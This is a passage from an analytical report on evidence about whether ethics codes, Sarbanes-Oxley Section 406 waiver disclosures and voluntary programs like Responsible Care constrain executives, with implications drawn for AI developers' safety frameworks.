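Healy and Serafeim describe a company where such a silence ended after a change at the top. The investment firm Altor bought Norsk Gjenvinning, Norway's largest waste management company, in 2011 and replaced its chief executive. An investigation then uncovered theft, accounting fraud and illegal dumping of hazardous waste. Many employees had known about this, but nobody had been willing to act, because the offenders brought in valuable customers and many were close to senior managers. A scandal could also have excluded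 the company from municipal contracts that provided 35% of its sales. More than half of the line managers lost their jobs in the cleanup, and some took customers with them. The new leaders presumably had much the same information as the old ones, but they had played no part in the earlier decisions and had no old colleagues to protect.

### Chief executives whom boards removed

Boards sometimes enforce a code against the most powerful person in the company. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard (HP) in August 2010 after a contractor accused him of sexual harassment. HP's investigation found no breach of its harassment policy, but it did find inaccurate expense reports and an undisclosed personal relationship with the contractor, which violated the company's standards of business conduct. HP had done well under Hurd, and its share price fell sharply on the next trading day,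 so the board was not using the code as an excuse to remove a failing leader. He left with about $12 million in severance, and Oracle hired him within weeks. Shareholders sued HP over the promises in its code and lost.

McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 for a consensual relationship with an employee, which company policy prohibited. The board classified the dismissal as without cause, so he kept pay and shares worth tens of millions of dollars. After a tip the following year, the company found evidence of relationships with three more employees and sued him. In 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million. Nestlé, by contrast, gave its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, no severance when it dismissed him in September 2025 for an undisclosed relationship with a direct subordinate. The board had ordered a second inquiry, with help from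 outside lawyers, after an initial internal one did not substantiate the allegation.

These cases closely resemble the hidden relationship described earlier. The rules were fairly specific, and investigators could check messages or expense reports. The directors had not taken part, so they could punish the chief executive without condemning their own decisions. Three famous cases are weak evidence that boards enforce codes on leaders for personal conduct and rarely for business decisions, especially because a chief executive's affair attracts more news coverage than most other reasons for a dismissal.

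In 2018, 89 chief executives were forced out at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, 39% of them for ethical misconduct, according to a count by PwC's consulting arm reported in the Daily Herald's *More CEOs were forced out for ethical lapses in 2018* (2019). It was the first year in which more were forced out for misconduct than for poor financial performance. But the misconduct cases involved only about 35 people, or one in every 70 companies.

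Earlier figures suggest that boards had gradually become stricter, but less dramatically than the 2018 result implies. PwC's *Global study on CEO trends indicates a significant uptick in CEOs forced* (2017) reports that dismissals for ethical lapses rose from 3.9% of all changes of chief executive in 2007–2011 to 5.3% in 2012–2016. Over the same period, all forced departures fell from 31.1% to 20.3% of the total, according to PwC's *Are CEOs Less Ethical Than in the Past*. Ethical lapses therefore rose from about one in eight forced departures to about one in four, but much of that increase occurred because boards dismissed fewer chief executives for other reasons.

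PwC's definition of an ethical lapse is too broad to isolate personal conduct. It covers fraud, bribery and insider trading, including by other employees. A chief executive forced out because subordinates paid bribes therefore falls into the same category as Easterbrook. But its breadth suggests that boards remove leaders over more than affairs and expense claims.

The COSO study gives clearer evidence on misconduct meant to benefit the company. By the end of the follow-up, 82% of the companies accused of accounting fraud had changed their chief executive, compared with 47% of similar companies. Only 7% had openly dismissed the chief executive, while 59% reported a resignation. Some of these resignations were probably forced, but the number is unknown. Boards evidently part with leaders who commit such misconduct. But the count begins with the last year of the fraud and does not separate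 chief executives who left before the public knew from those who left afterward. Share prices fell by an average of about 17% at the first news of a fraud, after which keeping the chief executive could cost the company more than replacing them.

The evidence is thinnest on lawful strategic decisions that break a company's own promise, and none of these datasets has a category for them. Boards do dismiss chief executives whose strategies lose money, but they do so because of the results, whether or not the executives broke a rule. BP replaced its chief executive, Tony Hayward, in October 2010, months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven people and left the company facing billions of dollars in costs. A board that enforces a safety framework has to act before such harm occurs.

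## Experiments and surveys that tested codes on managers

Most research on whether codes work has studied ordinary employees and found small benefits. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, surveyed 2,390 people at US organizations with more than 200 employees. About 71% had no managerial role, and 5.5% were senior managers. They reported how often in the past year they had seen misconduct at work, such as misleading promises to customers. Whether the organization had a code explained only about 2% of the variation in their answers. Schell-Busey pooled 36 earlier studies, nearly nine in ten American, and found that people at companies with a code behaved more ethically by 0.20 standard deviations, which puts the average person with a code ahead of about 58% of people without one. The effect was similar for ethical judgments (0.19) and somewhat larger for what people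 said they would do (0.28). About four in five of the pooled studies sampled working professionals, most often in marketing or sales, and 14% used students. Most relied on people's own reports.

Both researchers treat company leaders mainly as an influence on employees. Kaptein asked employees whether their managers were good role models for the code, set reasonable goals and would never authorize misconduct to meet a business target. Adding these ratings to his model raised the share of variation in reported misconduct that it explained from 18% to 31%. Local managers' ratings counted for about twice as much as senior managers' ratings. Where employees rated both groups low, neither the code's content nor the way the company communicated it made a clear difference. However, the same people rated their managers and reported the misconduct, and people who have seen a lot of misconduct will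 probably rate their managers lower. Even at face value, the result concerns what employees do when their leaders support a code and does not show whether a code restrains the leaders.

Surveys of managers are less encouraging. Schell-Busey describes one by Ekin and Tezolmez, in which 160 Turkish managers had only slightly more ethical intentions if their company had a code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paolillo and Vitell found that neither having a code nor enforcing it affected whether business managers would bribe an official. Among Dutch managers, Pater and Gils found that those with a code had less ethical intentions. Stohs and Brannick found that codes affected 348 Irish managers' judgments of unfair pricing and late payment, but not of tax evasion, pollution or unsafe products. That would make sense if Irish codes, like the American ones Mathews read, seldom mentioned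 product safety or the environment.

Surveys like these cannot separate the effect of a code from that of the company that adopted it. A company may write a code because it already has a problem, which could explain the Dutch result. The term "manager" also covers people who run a small department, and few researchers have studied people near the top of a company.

### Executives and controllers with a chance to misreport

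In three studies, Brief, Dukerich and colleagues (1996) tested the kind of people who commit accounting fraud. *What's Wrong with the Treadway Commission Report?* describes how they gave executives and controllers (who run a company's accounting) hypothetical situations in which they could misstate the accounts. The title refers to the Treadway Commission (1987), a private body that five American accounting and finance associations funded to examine fraudulent financial reporting.

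Brief and colleagues used an in-basket exercise. Schell-Busey explains that participants in such an exercise usually play a manager at an imaginary company and have limited time to work through a pile of memos. Most memos concern everyday business, but some offer a chance to act unethically. This mix makes the exercise more realistic and hides its purpose. The researchers gave a code to only some participants and compared how many in each group made a fraudulent decision.

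Misreporting was common in every group. Neither a code nor the participants' personal values made a significant difference, alone or in combination. A more specific code worked no better than a general one. When Schell-Busey converted the results for executives and controllers into the same units as her other studies, the average effect was 0.017 standard deviations, which is practically zero.

That is the most direct evidence that codes fail to restrain senior people, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.26, which includes the 0.20 that Schell-Busey found for individual behavior in general. A code might therefore help executives about as much as it helps anyone else, and these studies could have missed the effect.

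Hypothetical choices are also an uncertain guide to real ones. Participants may have been more reckless than they would be at work because they risked neither their jobs nor prison, or more careful because they had no bonus at stake. Someone who first reads a code during an exercise also hasn't seen how it is enforced, while an executive at a real company may remember a colleague who lost a job for breaking the code, or one who broke it and got promoted.

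Other evidence makes it more plausible that many executives would misreport. In a survey of 2,825 executives by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, 42% said they could justify certain questionable practices to meet financial targets (Gaetano, 2016, *42 Percent of Execs OK With Some Unethical Behavior to Meet Targets*). These practices included changing the assumptions behind the company's valuations and reserves, and making its policy on product returns more flexible. A more flexible returns policy may be harmless, so the 42% figure does not measure how many executives would commit fraud.

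Superiors may influence employees' conduct more than codes do. Schell-Busey summarizes a survey of 188 accountants in which D'Aquila found that the tone set by management affected whether they would submit fraudulent financial statements, but codes did not. Simmons, Hermanson and Popova later ran an experiment with 92 financial executives from US public companies, reported in *Non-GAAP Reporting Decisions and the Enhanced Fraud Triangle*. It examined how controllers respond when the finance chief presses them to manipulate a measure of profit that falls outside the official accounting rules. A chief executive can put the same pressure on a whole finance department.

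### When finance chiefs consult the code

In *Symbolic or Substantive Document?* (2005), Stevens, Steensma and colleagues studied when executives take a code into account. They surveyed 302 senior financial executives, such as finance chiefs and vice presidents of finance, about how far they used their company's code in strategic decisions. According to a press release on Newswise, a research news service, the researchers interviewed the executives by telephone, and all of their companies had a formal code.

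Executives were more likely to use the code if they felt pressure to do so from market stakeholders, the researchers' term for groups that do business with the company or own part of it, such as customers, suppliers and shareholders. They also used it more if they believed it improved the company's culture and image, and if the company built it into daily work through training. Market pressure had a larger effect on those who thought the code would help the company's image. Pressure from regulators, government bodies and courts had no separate effect.

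The survey does not support the researchers' broad conclusion that regulatory mandates "may not be an effective means to constrain executive indiscretion". It measured the pressure executives felt, not how they behaved before and after a law took effect. Large American companies face many of the same regulators, so the executives' answers may have varied too little to reveal an effect. Regulators can also put pressure on executives indirectly, because shareholders complain when a large fine lowers the share price.

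A more basic weakness of the survey is that executives reported on their own use of the code. Someone who believes in codes, or wants to sound responsible on the telephone, will probably report using one. Research that compares finance officers' codes with later corrections to company accounts at least relies on events outside the executive's control. An executive can also take a code into account without obeying it. The researchers mention Enron, whose code ran to more than 60 pages, with little sign that executives used it in their strategic decisions. Enron executives could still have given an interviewer much the same answers as honest executives would.

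Even so, this is the only one of these studies that deals with strategic decisions, and its main result is plausible. Executives pay attention to customers and shareholders. These groups often want executives to obey a code, since shareholders lose money when a fraud comes to light, but they may not want executives to obey a safety framework. If customers are waiting for a more capable model and shareholders expect the revenue, market pressure would push the chief executive toward an early release.

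### Managers who could sign the code

In *Can a Code of Ethics Improve Manager Behavior and Investor Confidence?* (2013), Davidson and Douglas Stevens (not John Stevens, who worked on the telephone survey) tested whether it matters that a manager personally promises to follow a code. The participants were 124 students, 112 of them undergraduates, at a large university in the southeastern United States. A computer assigned half to play investors and half managers, though the instructions used the neutral labels "Player A" and "Player B".

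In each of the game's nine rounds, the investor received between $5 and $13 and decided how much of it to send to the manager. The computer tripled that sum, and the manager decided how much to send back. For example, an investor who sent $6 gave the manager $18 to divide. If the manager returned $9, both gained, but if the manager kept everything, the investor lost $6. Partners changed after every round, did not know each other's identity and had no way to punish each other. A purely selfish manager would therefore return nothing, and an investor who expected this would send nothing.

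Davidson and Stevens divided the students into three groups. The first played without a code. In the second, managers read a short code at the start of each round committing them to good faith, fairness, honesty and integrity, then clicked a button to continue. Managers in the third group read the same code but could also certify it by entering a personal four-digit number. Before deciding how much to send, the investor learned whether the manager had certified the code.

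| | No code | Code only | Code with certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the investment that managers returned | 63.5% | 59.5% | 89.3% |
| In rounds 1–4 | 64.5% | 74.7% | 100.3% |
| In rounds 6–9 | 60.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% |
| Average share of their money that investors sent | 36.9% | 31.7% | 49.6% |
| In rounds 1–4 | 38.3% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| In rounds 6–9 | 35.9% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| Share of investments on which managers returned nothing | 24.4% | 29.7% | 12.6% |

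A return of 100% means the investor got back exactly what they had sent. Over the whole game, the code alone made no significant difference to either side. Managers who only read it started fairly generous, but by the later rounds they returned less than managers who had no code, and investors reduced what they sent. Davidson and Stevens think the code raised investors' expectations and managers then disappointed them. When managers could certify the code, they returned much more and investors sent more.

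The researchers explain this with the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms, in which many people follow a norm only if they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. A public signature makes the norm harder to ignore and adds a second norm, that people should keep their promises. The students' answers after the game fit this explanation. Managers who had been free to certify tended to agree that returning nothing would have been unethical, while the other managers were close to neutral.

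Managers declined to sign only six times, and in five of those cases they returned nothing. Refusal was therefore a strong warning, but managers who had signed also kept all of the money about 16 times. Investors may have trusted the signatures too much. They sent a larger share of their money in the later rounds than in the early ones, even though managers were by then returning less, and on average less than investors had sent. The increase in investment was small enough to be due to chance, but investors clearly did not become more cautious.

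The participants in the experiment were students, who earned about $21 on average. No group of managers made a promise without a code, so the promise alone may explain the entire effect. The main statistical tests also count every decision as a separate observation, although the same 21 managers made all the decisions in the certification group. A few unusually honest or selfish managers could therefore have strongly influenced the results, which are less certain than the tests imply.

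### Why the results differ

Neither of the two experiments found that a code helped by itself. But other experiments have found that a code can work without a signature. Schell-Busey describes one by Hegarty and Sims, in which 91 business students played a regional sales manager who could pay kickbacks. Students who knew of a company code behaved more ethically. In an in-basket exercise with MBA students, which Kaptein summarizes, Laczniak and Inderrieden found that codes helped only if they came with penalties. Perhaps students take a written code more seriously than executives do because they have not yet seen companies ignore one. The offenses also differ, since a kickback is easy to recognize, while an executive can defend a doubtful accounting estimate as a matter of judgment.

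A code's effect may also depend on who loses from the misconduct. In the game, a manager who keeps the money takes it from one person, who has just trusted the manager with it. An executive who inflates profits deceives thousands of unknown shareholders and may believe that this protects the company and its staff. Under Umphress and Bingham's theory of loyal wrongdoing, a code would have less effect on the executive.

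Schell-Busey tried a similar test, comparing acts that harm the company with acts that harm society. About half of the pooled studies dealt only with acts against society and just 8% only with acts against the company, so they suit this comparison better than the content of codes might suggest. She found no clear difference in how codes affected individual behavior, but only one of the eight results on behavior was purely about acts against the company, which is far too few to rule out a difference.

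The table applies the four transfer questions to the people in these studies and to a board that has adopted a safety framework.

| | Executives and controllers (Brief and colleagues) | Financial executives (Stevens and colleagues) | Student managers (Davidson and Stevens) | Board with a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone above the bound person want the rule kept? | Officially yes | Officially yes | No; the investor does, but cannot punish | Nobody inside the company |
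| Does a breach hurt or help the firm? | Helps at first | Not measured | Hurts the investor | Helps at first |
| Can the bound person change the rule? | Usually not alone | Usually not alone | No | Yes |
| Can others see a breach? | An auditor might | Not measured | Yes, at once | Only in part |

Brief and colleagues' study most resembles the board's situation in the effect of a breach, and Davidson and Stevens's study most resembles it in the lack of a superior. Encouragingly, a promise still had an effect when nobody could overrule or dismiss the manager. None of the researchers studied people who could rewrite the rule whenever it became inconvenient.

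### A chief executive's promise to follow a safety framework

Some chief executives sign codes. Davidson and Stevens cite a 2008 survey by Orin in which 31% of company codes included signatures by upper management. They also reprint Starbucks' 2003 code for its chief executive and finance leaders, which ends with a line for a signature and a date.

A chief executive who publicly commits to a safety framework resembles the student who certified the code, because both voluntarily make a promise to people who are deciding whether to trust them. The chief executive should feel more bound in one respect, because the students were anonymous and met each partner only briefly, whereas journalists, employees and politicians can remind a chief executive of a broken promise for years. Davidson and Stevens similarly call their experiment a demanding test of codes, since people in real organizations are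 seldom anonymous and usually face some penalty.

The game is less like an AI company's situation in who receives the promise. In the game, the investor hears the promise, loses money if the manager breaks it, and can protect himself by sending less to the next manager. An AI company's investors may profit if the company breaks its promise. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may have no dealings with the company, so they have nothing to withhold.

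The timing also differs, because the students renewed their promise at the start of every round, minutes before they decided what to return. A chief executive may have endorsed a framework years before the release that tests it, and perhaps only in the company's name. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to the experiment, because the chief executive has to make a decision on each one. A developer could go further and have its chief executive sign a public statement before every major release, confirming that the company has met the conditions in its framework. Refusing to sign would then be informative, as it was in the game.

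A vaguely worded code can still affect behavior. The code the students certified contained no numbers, yet it affected how much they returned. But the investor could see exactly how much that was. Outsiders who read that a company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk usually have no comparable figure to check, so they might become more trusting without good reason, as the investors in the certification group may have done.

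Unlike the students, the chief executive can also help change the promise. A student who had received $18 could keep it all, but could not first reword the code to permit this. After an amendment, a chief executive may sincerely feel that he has kept his word. A personal commitment would be harder to escape this way if it also covered amendments, for example by promising several months' notice before the company loosens a rule. Davidson and Stevens's game could test this if some managers were free to revise the code after the investor had sent the money.

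## Ethics codes for senior officers after Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, is the clearest attempt to aim codes at the people who run a company. Unlike the managers in Davidson and Stevens's game, public companies in the United States can rewrite their codes, but since 2003 Section 406 has required them to tell investors when they change the code for their top officers or let one of them depart from it. Most federal pressure on companies to police themselves concerns breaches of the law. In *From Loyalty to Conflict*, Rodrigues (2009) describes Section 406 as the only direct federal regulation of the conflict-of-interest rules in companies' own codes.

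### What companies have to disclose

Section 406 directs the SEC to make companies disclose certain facts, but it does not require them to have a code. The SEC wrote the detailed rules in January 2003.

A company must state whether it has a code of ethics for its senior officers and, if not, explain why. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers only the finance chief and the head of accounting, but the SEC added the chief executive. A company with a code must make it public by attaching it to the annual report, posting it online or sending a free copy to anyone who asks. It must also promptly disclose every amendment to the code and every waiver for one of these officers. It can do this on its website or in a Form 8-K, the report companies file with the SEC when something important happens between regular reports.

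Under the SEC's definition, a company grants a waiver when it approves a "material departure" from the code. It also grants one implicitly if an executive officer learns of such a departure and the company takes no action within a reasonable time. Without the implicit waiver rule, a board could avoid disclosure by ignoring a departure instead of approving it.

The rules leave most of a code's content to the company. A code must promote honest conduct, including the ethical handling of conflicts of interest, but it need not forbid any particular deal. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress banned loans to senior executives, as Langevoort (2010) points out in *Placebo Statutes?*, but it did not ban executives from doing business with their own company. Section 406 does not even require prompt disclosure of such a deal unless it departs from the company's code.

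Manne (2007), in *The Hydraulic Theory of Disclosure Regulation and Other Costs of Disclosure*, quotes the former Enron prosecutor John Kroger on the reasoning behind the law: investors might have looked more closely at Enron's deals if the company had been forced to announce that it was waiving its code. A board that expects such attention may also refuse the waiver.

### One waiver at 200 companies

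Companies disclosed very few waivers. Rodrigues read the Forms 8-K about codes of ethics from the first half of 2007 and found 56 amendments, 42 new codes and four filings that disclosed waivers. The waivers were mundane. One company let its chief executive donate shares to charity when insiders could not trade. Another had rented a private plane partly owned by its officers and shareholders, apparently at the market price or less.

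A low number of disclosed waivers is hard to interpret. The law may have led boards to refuse exceptions they would once have granted. Companies may also have granted exceptions without disclosing them, or written codes so permissive that nobody needed an exception. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to find out which deals the executives made.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller found a way to do this in *Placebo Ethics* (2010). A separate SEC rule, Item 404 of Regulation S-K, requires companies to report related-party transactions, in which an insider or an insider's close relative has a material interest. When Rodrigues described the rule in 2009, it covered deals worth more than $120,000. Companies must report these deals in the annual proxy statement, which shareholders receive before voting at the annual meeting, whether or not the company's code permits them.

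The researchers could therefore check a deal in the proxy statement against the company's code and its disclosed waivers. If the code prohibited the deal, a company that had disclosed no waiver had apparently broken the law. If the code did not prohibit it, the company needed no waiver, but the code also did nothing to stop the kind of conflict that had prompted the law.

Rodrigues and Stegemoller found only one disclosed waiver in five years among 200 randomly selected companies, although transactions involving conflicts of interest were evidently more common. In 33 instances, companies appeared to have violated Section 406. In another 70, companies avoided a violation because their codes were too weak to forbid the conflict.

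The researchers also searched for every waiver that public companies had filed with the SEC in the six years after the Act passed, and found 36. This undercounts disclosed waivers, because companies could disclose them on their websites instead. Compliance Week's *Ethics Waivers Rare Most Posted on Corporate Web Sites* reports that most companies that disclosed waivers did so on their websites. But disclosure on websites does not account for the 70 instances in which the code itself allowed the conflict.

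Rodrigues and Stegemoller then ran event studies, which test whether a company's share price moves unusually when news comes out. Share prices generally did not react to the waivers. They infer that companies use waivers to disclose harmless exceptions and reveal troubling ones less openly, if at all. The four filings from 2007 are consistent with that explanation. However, investors may also have overlooked some of the announcements, and 36 waivers is a small sample.

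Manne, commenting on the findings in Truth on the Market's *Disclosure of Ethics Waivers under SOX* (2010), made the more serious objection that Rodrigues and Stegemoller say companies watered down their codes but did not show that the codes had been stricter before 2002. Perhaps most companies had always had a vague conflict-of-interest clause. Manne also rejected the suggestion that a code might be illegal merely because it permits related-party deals, since he knew of no court or SEC ruling to that effect.

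### Approvals that do not count as waivers

Langevoort agreed that Section 406 had produced little of value, but he thought Rodrigues and Stegemoller were wrong to expect codes to forbid every deal between an executive and the company. Such a deal may benefit the company, for example if a director sells it a building at a fair price. State corporate law generally allows these deals if the insider discloses the conflict and independent directors find the terms fair, and a typical code sets out the same procedure.

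If a company's code prohibits a deal "unless independent directors approve it" and they do, one can argue that the company has followed its code and has no waiver to disclose, but also that a code meant to prevent conflicts of interest has allowed one. The SEC's phrase "material departure" does not settle whether the approval counts as a waiver.

In December 2002, before the SEC's rule on ethics codes was final, a committee of the American Bar Association wrote to the SEC that a company does not grant a waiver when it investigates or interprets its code and concludes that nobody has violated it. The committee asked the SEC to say so in the rule. The SEC neither adopted nor rejected this reading, and Langevoort suspects that securities lawyers quickly spread it among themselves. He knew of no prominent case in which the SEC had challenged that reading.

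This reading also appeared in legal advice and company codes. Langevoort cites two examples from Mori's *A Proposal to Revise the SEC Instructions for Reporting Waivers*. A well-known corporate lawyer had urged clients to narrow what they might treat as a waiver, and one company stated in its code that an approval is not a waiver. Enron's code had let the board approve conflicts, although insiders called the board's decision a waiver. Under the bar committee's reading, Enron might have had nothing to disclose.

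Rodrigues and Stegemoller criticized both the lawyers and the SEC for defeating the purpose of the law. Langevoort mostly blamed Congress. He considered Section 406 one of several provisions in the Act that were "mainly rhetorical". He argued that Congress could have written "approval" instead of "waiver" if it had wanted prompt disclosure of executives' conflicts, and that it had given the SEC only six months to finish this rule along with several far more important ones. He also doubted that a stricter rule would have exposed the worst deals, because people cheating their company will not describe the deal honestly in a public filing.

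His explanation makes the result less surprising, but the result still reflects just as badly on the law. The explanation also limits what one can conclude about disclosure in general, because nobody has seen how companies would behave under a rule that covered approvals and that the SEC enforced.

### Fewer corrections to company accounts

The most favorable evidence for these codes concerns false accounts. In *Sarbanes–Oxley Section 406 Code of Ethics for Senior Financial Officers*, Ahluwalia, Ferrell and colleagues (2018) tracked companies as they adopted a code for their finance officers, and checked in 2011 that the codes were still in place. They measured the effect by restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, and concluded that adopting a code makes financial reporting more honest. *Belmont Business Ethics Professors Validate Effectiveness of Sarbanes Oxley 406*, a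 news item from Belmont University, where two of the researchers taught, presents the result as proof that the law itself works.

The result deserves some weight, but the companies chose whether and when to adopt a code. A company with a careful finance chief and a demanding audit committee may adopt one early, and would probably have made fewer accounting errors anyway. Another company may adopt a code after a scandal and replace its finance department at the same time. In both cases, the code would appear to have reduced errors when something else was responsible.

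Other reforms from the same period make the result still harder to interpret. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (U.S. Congress, 2002) also set new rules for audit committees, prohibited improper influence on auditors and made company leaders take responsibility for financial reports. Executives could forfeit bonuses after certain restatements, and management had to assess the company's internal controls. These reforms could all reduce accounting errors. The threat to bonuses could also discourage executives from admitting errors, so restatements could fall without accounts becoming more honest.

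Companies that already had a strong code for finance officers before 2002 could help separate the code's effect from that of the other reforms. If restatements fell just as much at those companies, the other reforms probably caused the decline. The experiments by Brief and colleagues avoided self-selection and found no clear effect, but they were too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

Such a benefit would not contradict Rodrigues and Stegemoller's findings, because they studied whether companies disclose exceptions to a code, while Ahluwalia and colleagues studied what happens when a company adopts one. A rule against false accounts also has much stronger outside support than a rule about an executive's business interests. Even if the board weakens the code, accounting standards and securities law still prohibit false profit figures, and auditors check the figures every year.

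### Why weakening a rule is cheaper than disclosing an exception

Some legal scholars had predicted narrow codes before anyone had studied the disclosures. Manne quotes an unsigned 2003 note in the Harvard Law Review, which warned that company lawyers might advise boards to write very narrow codes so that they never had to disclose a waiver. The lawyers would fear that investors might misunderstand even a sensible waiver, or that a court would later criticize it if the deal it allowed went badly. A 2004 handbook for lawyers advised that "the less frequently a [c]ompany needs to grant waivers, the better", though it warned companies not to draft their codes solely for that purpose.

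Manne argued that when a disclosure rule makes one kind of behavior more burdensome, people look for an easier substitute, which may be no better. With codes of ethics, the easier substitute is to relax the code. He compared this to seat belt laws, under which drivers who feel safer may drive less carefully and put pedestrians at greater risk.

Suppose a company wants to rent a warehouse from its finance chief's brother, and the directors think the rent is fair. If the code forbids all business with officers' relatives, the board has to grant a waiver to rent it and disclose that waiver within days, whereas a code that forbids only unfair deals lets the board approve the lease with no waiver to disclose. The lease may still appear in the next proxy statement, but perhaps months later and with nothing to suggest an exception to the code.

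Section 406 requires companies to disclose both amendments and waivers, but the two disclosures reveal different things.

| What the board does | What the company discloses under Section 406 |
|---|---|
| Waives the rule for a named officer | The waiver and its nature |
| Approves a deal under a procedure in the code | Nothing, on the bar committee's reading |
| Amends the rule before the deal | The new wording, but not the deal it will permit |
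| Writes a permissive code from the start | The code |

An amendment also covers every later deal of the same kind. A board that expects ten such deals would have to publish ten waivers under the strict rule, but only one amendment if it relaxes the rule first. Many amendments are routine, so one that matters can easily escape notice. *A thematic analysis of code of ethics disclosures*, by Cullinan, Holowczak and colleagues, used software to sort all 2,121 disclosures of amendments and waivers in Forms 8-K from 2004 to 2020 by topic. One topic was about waivers and three were about amendments: updates and clarifications, the merging or splitting of codes, and substantive changes. Companies filed fewer disclosures in later years, and updates and clarifications became the most common kind.

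This also means that the 56 amendments from 2007 were not all attempts to avoid a waiver, and most may have been routine updates. There is little direct evidence that Section 406 caused companies to weaken their codes. The legal scholar Joshua Newberg, whom Rodrigues cites, judged the changes that followed the law fairly modest. A strict code can be useful to a company, because it is easier to discipline a buyer for accepting gifts from suppliers if the chief executive may not accept them either.

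The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that companies writing their own rules tend to word them so that they seldom need a public exception, whether they did so before Sarbanes-Oxley or because of it. Requiring them to disclose exceptions therefore reveals little. Companies worded their rules this way even though conflicts of interest can cost them money, which gives an independent board a reason to want a strict rule.

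Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed replacing the waiver rule with a requirement that companies immediately disclose any related-party transaction with the chief executive, the finance chief or the head of accounting, whatever the code says. A company could still weaken its code, but doing so would no longer let it avoid disclosure.

The SEC has been considering changes in the opposite direction. In January 2026, its chair announced a review of the remaining parts of Regulation S-K, which contains the rules on codes and related-party transactions. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) said the goal was to stop forcing companies to disclose immaterial information. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested raising the value above which companies must report related-party transactions. In a May 2026 client note, another law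 firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), described an SEC proposal to end the extra reporting of such deals required of smaller companies. Either change would save companies some work but remove part of the evidence that Rodrigues and Stegemoller used to check the codes.

### What this predicts for safety frameworks

AI developers face a similar choice when a safety framework would block a release. A developer could announce an exception for the model, which would attract criticism and raise the question of why the rule exists. It could also amend the framework first, or decide that the model meets the existing rule. The experience with Section 406 suggests that developers will rarely announce exceptions and will prefer the other two options.

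It also suggests that companies will tend to replace fixed conditions with judgments. Outsiders can recognize when a company breaks a rule that requires a particular safeguard before release. If the rule requires only "sufficient" safeguards, the company's leaders decide what is sufficient, so they seldom need an exception. When they approve a release under such a rule, they are in much the same position as directors who approve a conflict of interest under a permissive code.

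An AI company may have a stronger incentive to weaken its rules, because a strict safety framework can delay revenue, whereas a strict conflict-of-interest rule protects the company's money.

A weakened safety framework, however, is harder to overlook than a weakened code of ethics. Few developers have published one, and researchers and journalists compare the versions line by line. If that attention makes developers reluctant to amend their frameworks, they have more reason to rely on flexible wording and generous interpretation, which leave no edited text to compare. Attention also restrains a company only if readers can act on what they find. Cullinan and colleagues found that unusual trading volume and volatility, but no significant change in share prices, followed filings about ethics codes, so investors apparently noticed the filings but did not agree that they mattered.

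Developers have already amended their frameworks, but the number of amendments alone doesn't explain why. If new knowledge is the main reason, some amendments should tighten rules in ways that burden the company, and developers should not tend to loosen rules just before releases that the old version would have blocked. Anthropic's longer testing interval, which followed a missed deadline, is hard to classify by this test.

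Outsiders could judge such cases better if they had something like the proxy statements. A regulator could require developers to publish the same facts at every major release, such as the results of specified tests and the safeguards in place that day, whatever their frameworks say. Anyone could then compare the release with the framework that applied a month or a year earlier. The developer would still supply the facts, as companies do in their proxy statements, so the reliability of the comparison would depend on the penalties for misreporting.

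## How well companies keep public promises about strategy

Section 406 concerns rules for a few senior officers, but companies have also made public promises about what the whole company will do, such as polluting less or treating workers better. These promises may be a closer comparison for a safety framework than any code of conduct, because the leaders who make them can also drop them. Researchers have followed up on several of these promises, in some cases with yearly figures on what the companies did.

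### A chemical industry program without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the whole industry's reputation suffered. In 1989 its main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a program that every member had to join. It included six sets of rules, which the association called codes, with more than 100 management practices on pollution, worker safety, emergencies and other matters. These rules govern how a company runs its plants, so they are more like a safety framework than a code of conduct.

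King and Lenox (2000) explained in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that complying was easy. The rules on pollution called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but left the amount to each company, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

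King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless cut their pollution faster than other companies, using the emissions reports that plants must file with the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of these companies were members at any one time, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

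Members were dirtier than comparable companies at the start, and they did not improve faster. In the simpler models they improved slightly more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore decent evidence that the program did not speed up pollution cuts, and weaker evidence that it slowed them. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look worse than they were.

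The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members of Responsible Care cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. The members' large improvement is therefore weak evidence that the program worked.

Companies still had a reason to join. King and Lenox point out that the program was meant to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical companies after the program began.

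### What outside audits changed

The trade association later tightened the program. In 2002 it announced that a new management system would replace the old codes, and from 2005 it required members to be certified by independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

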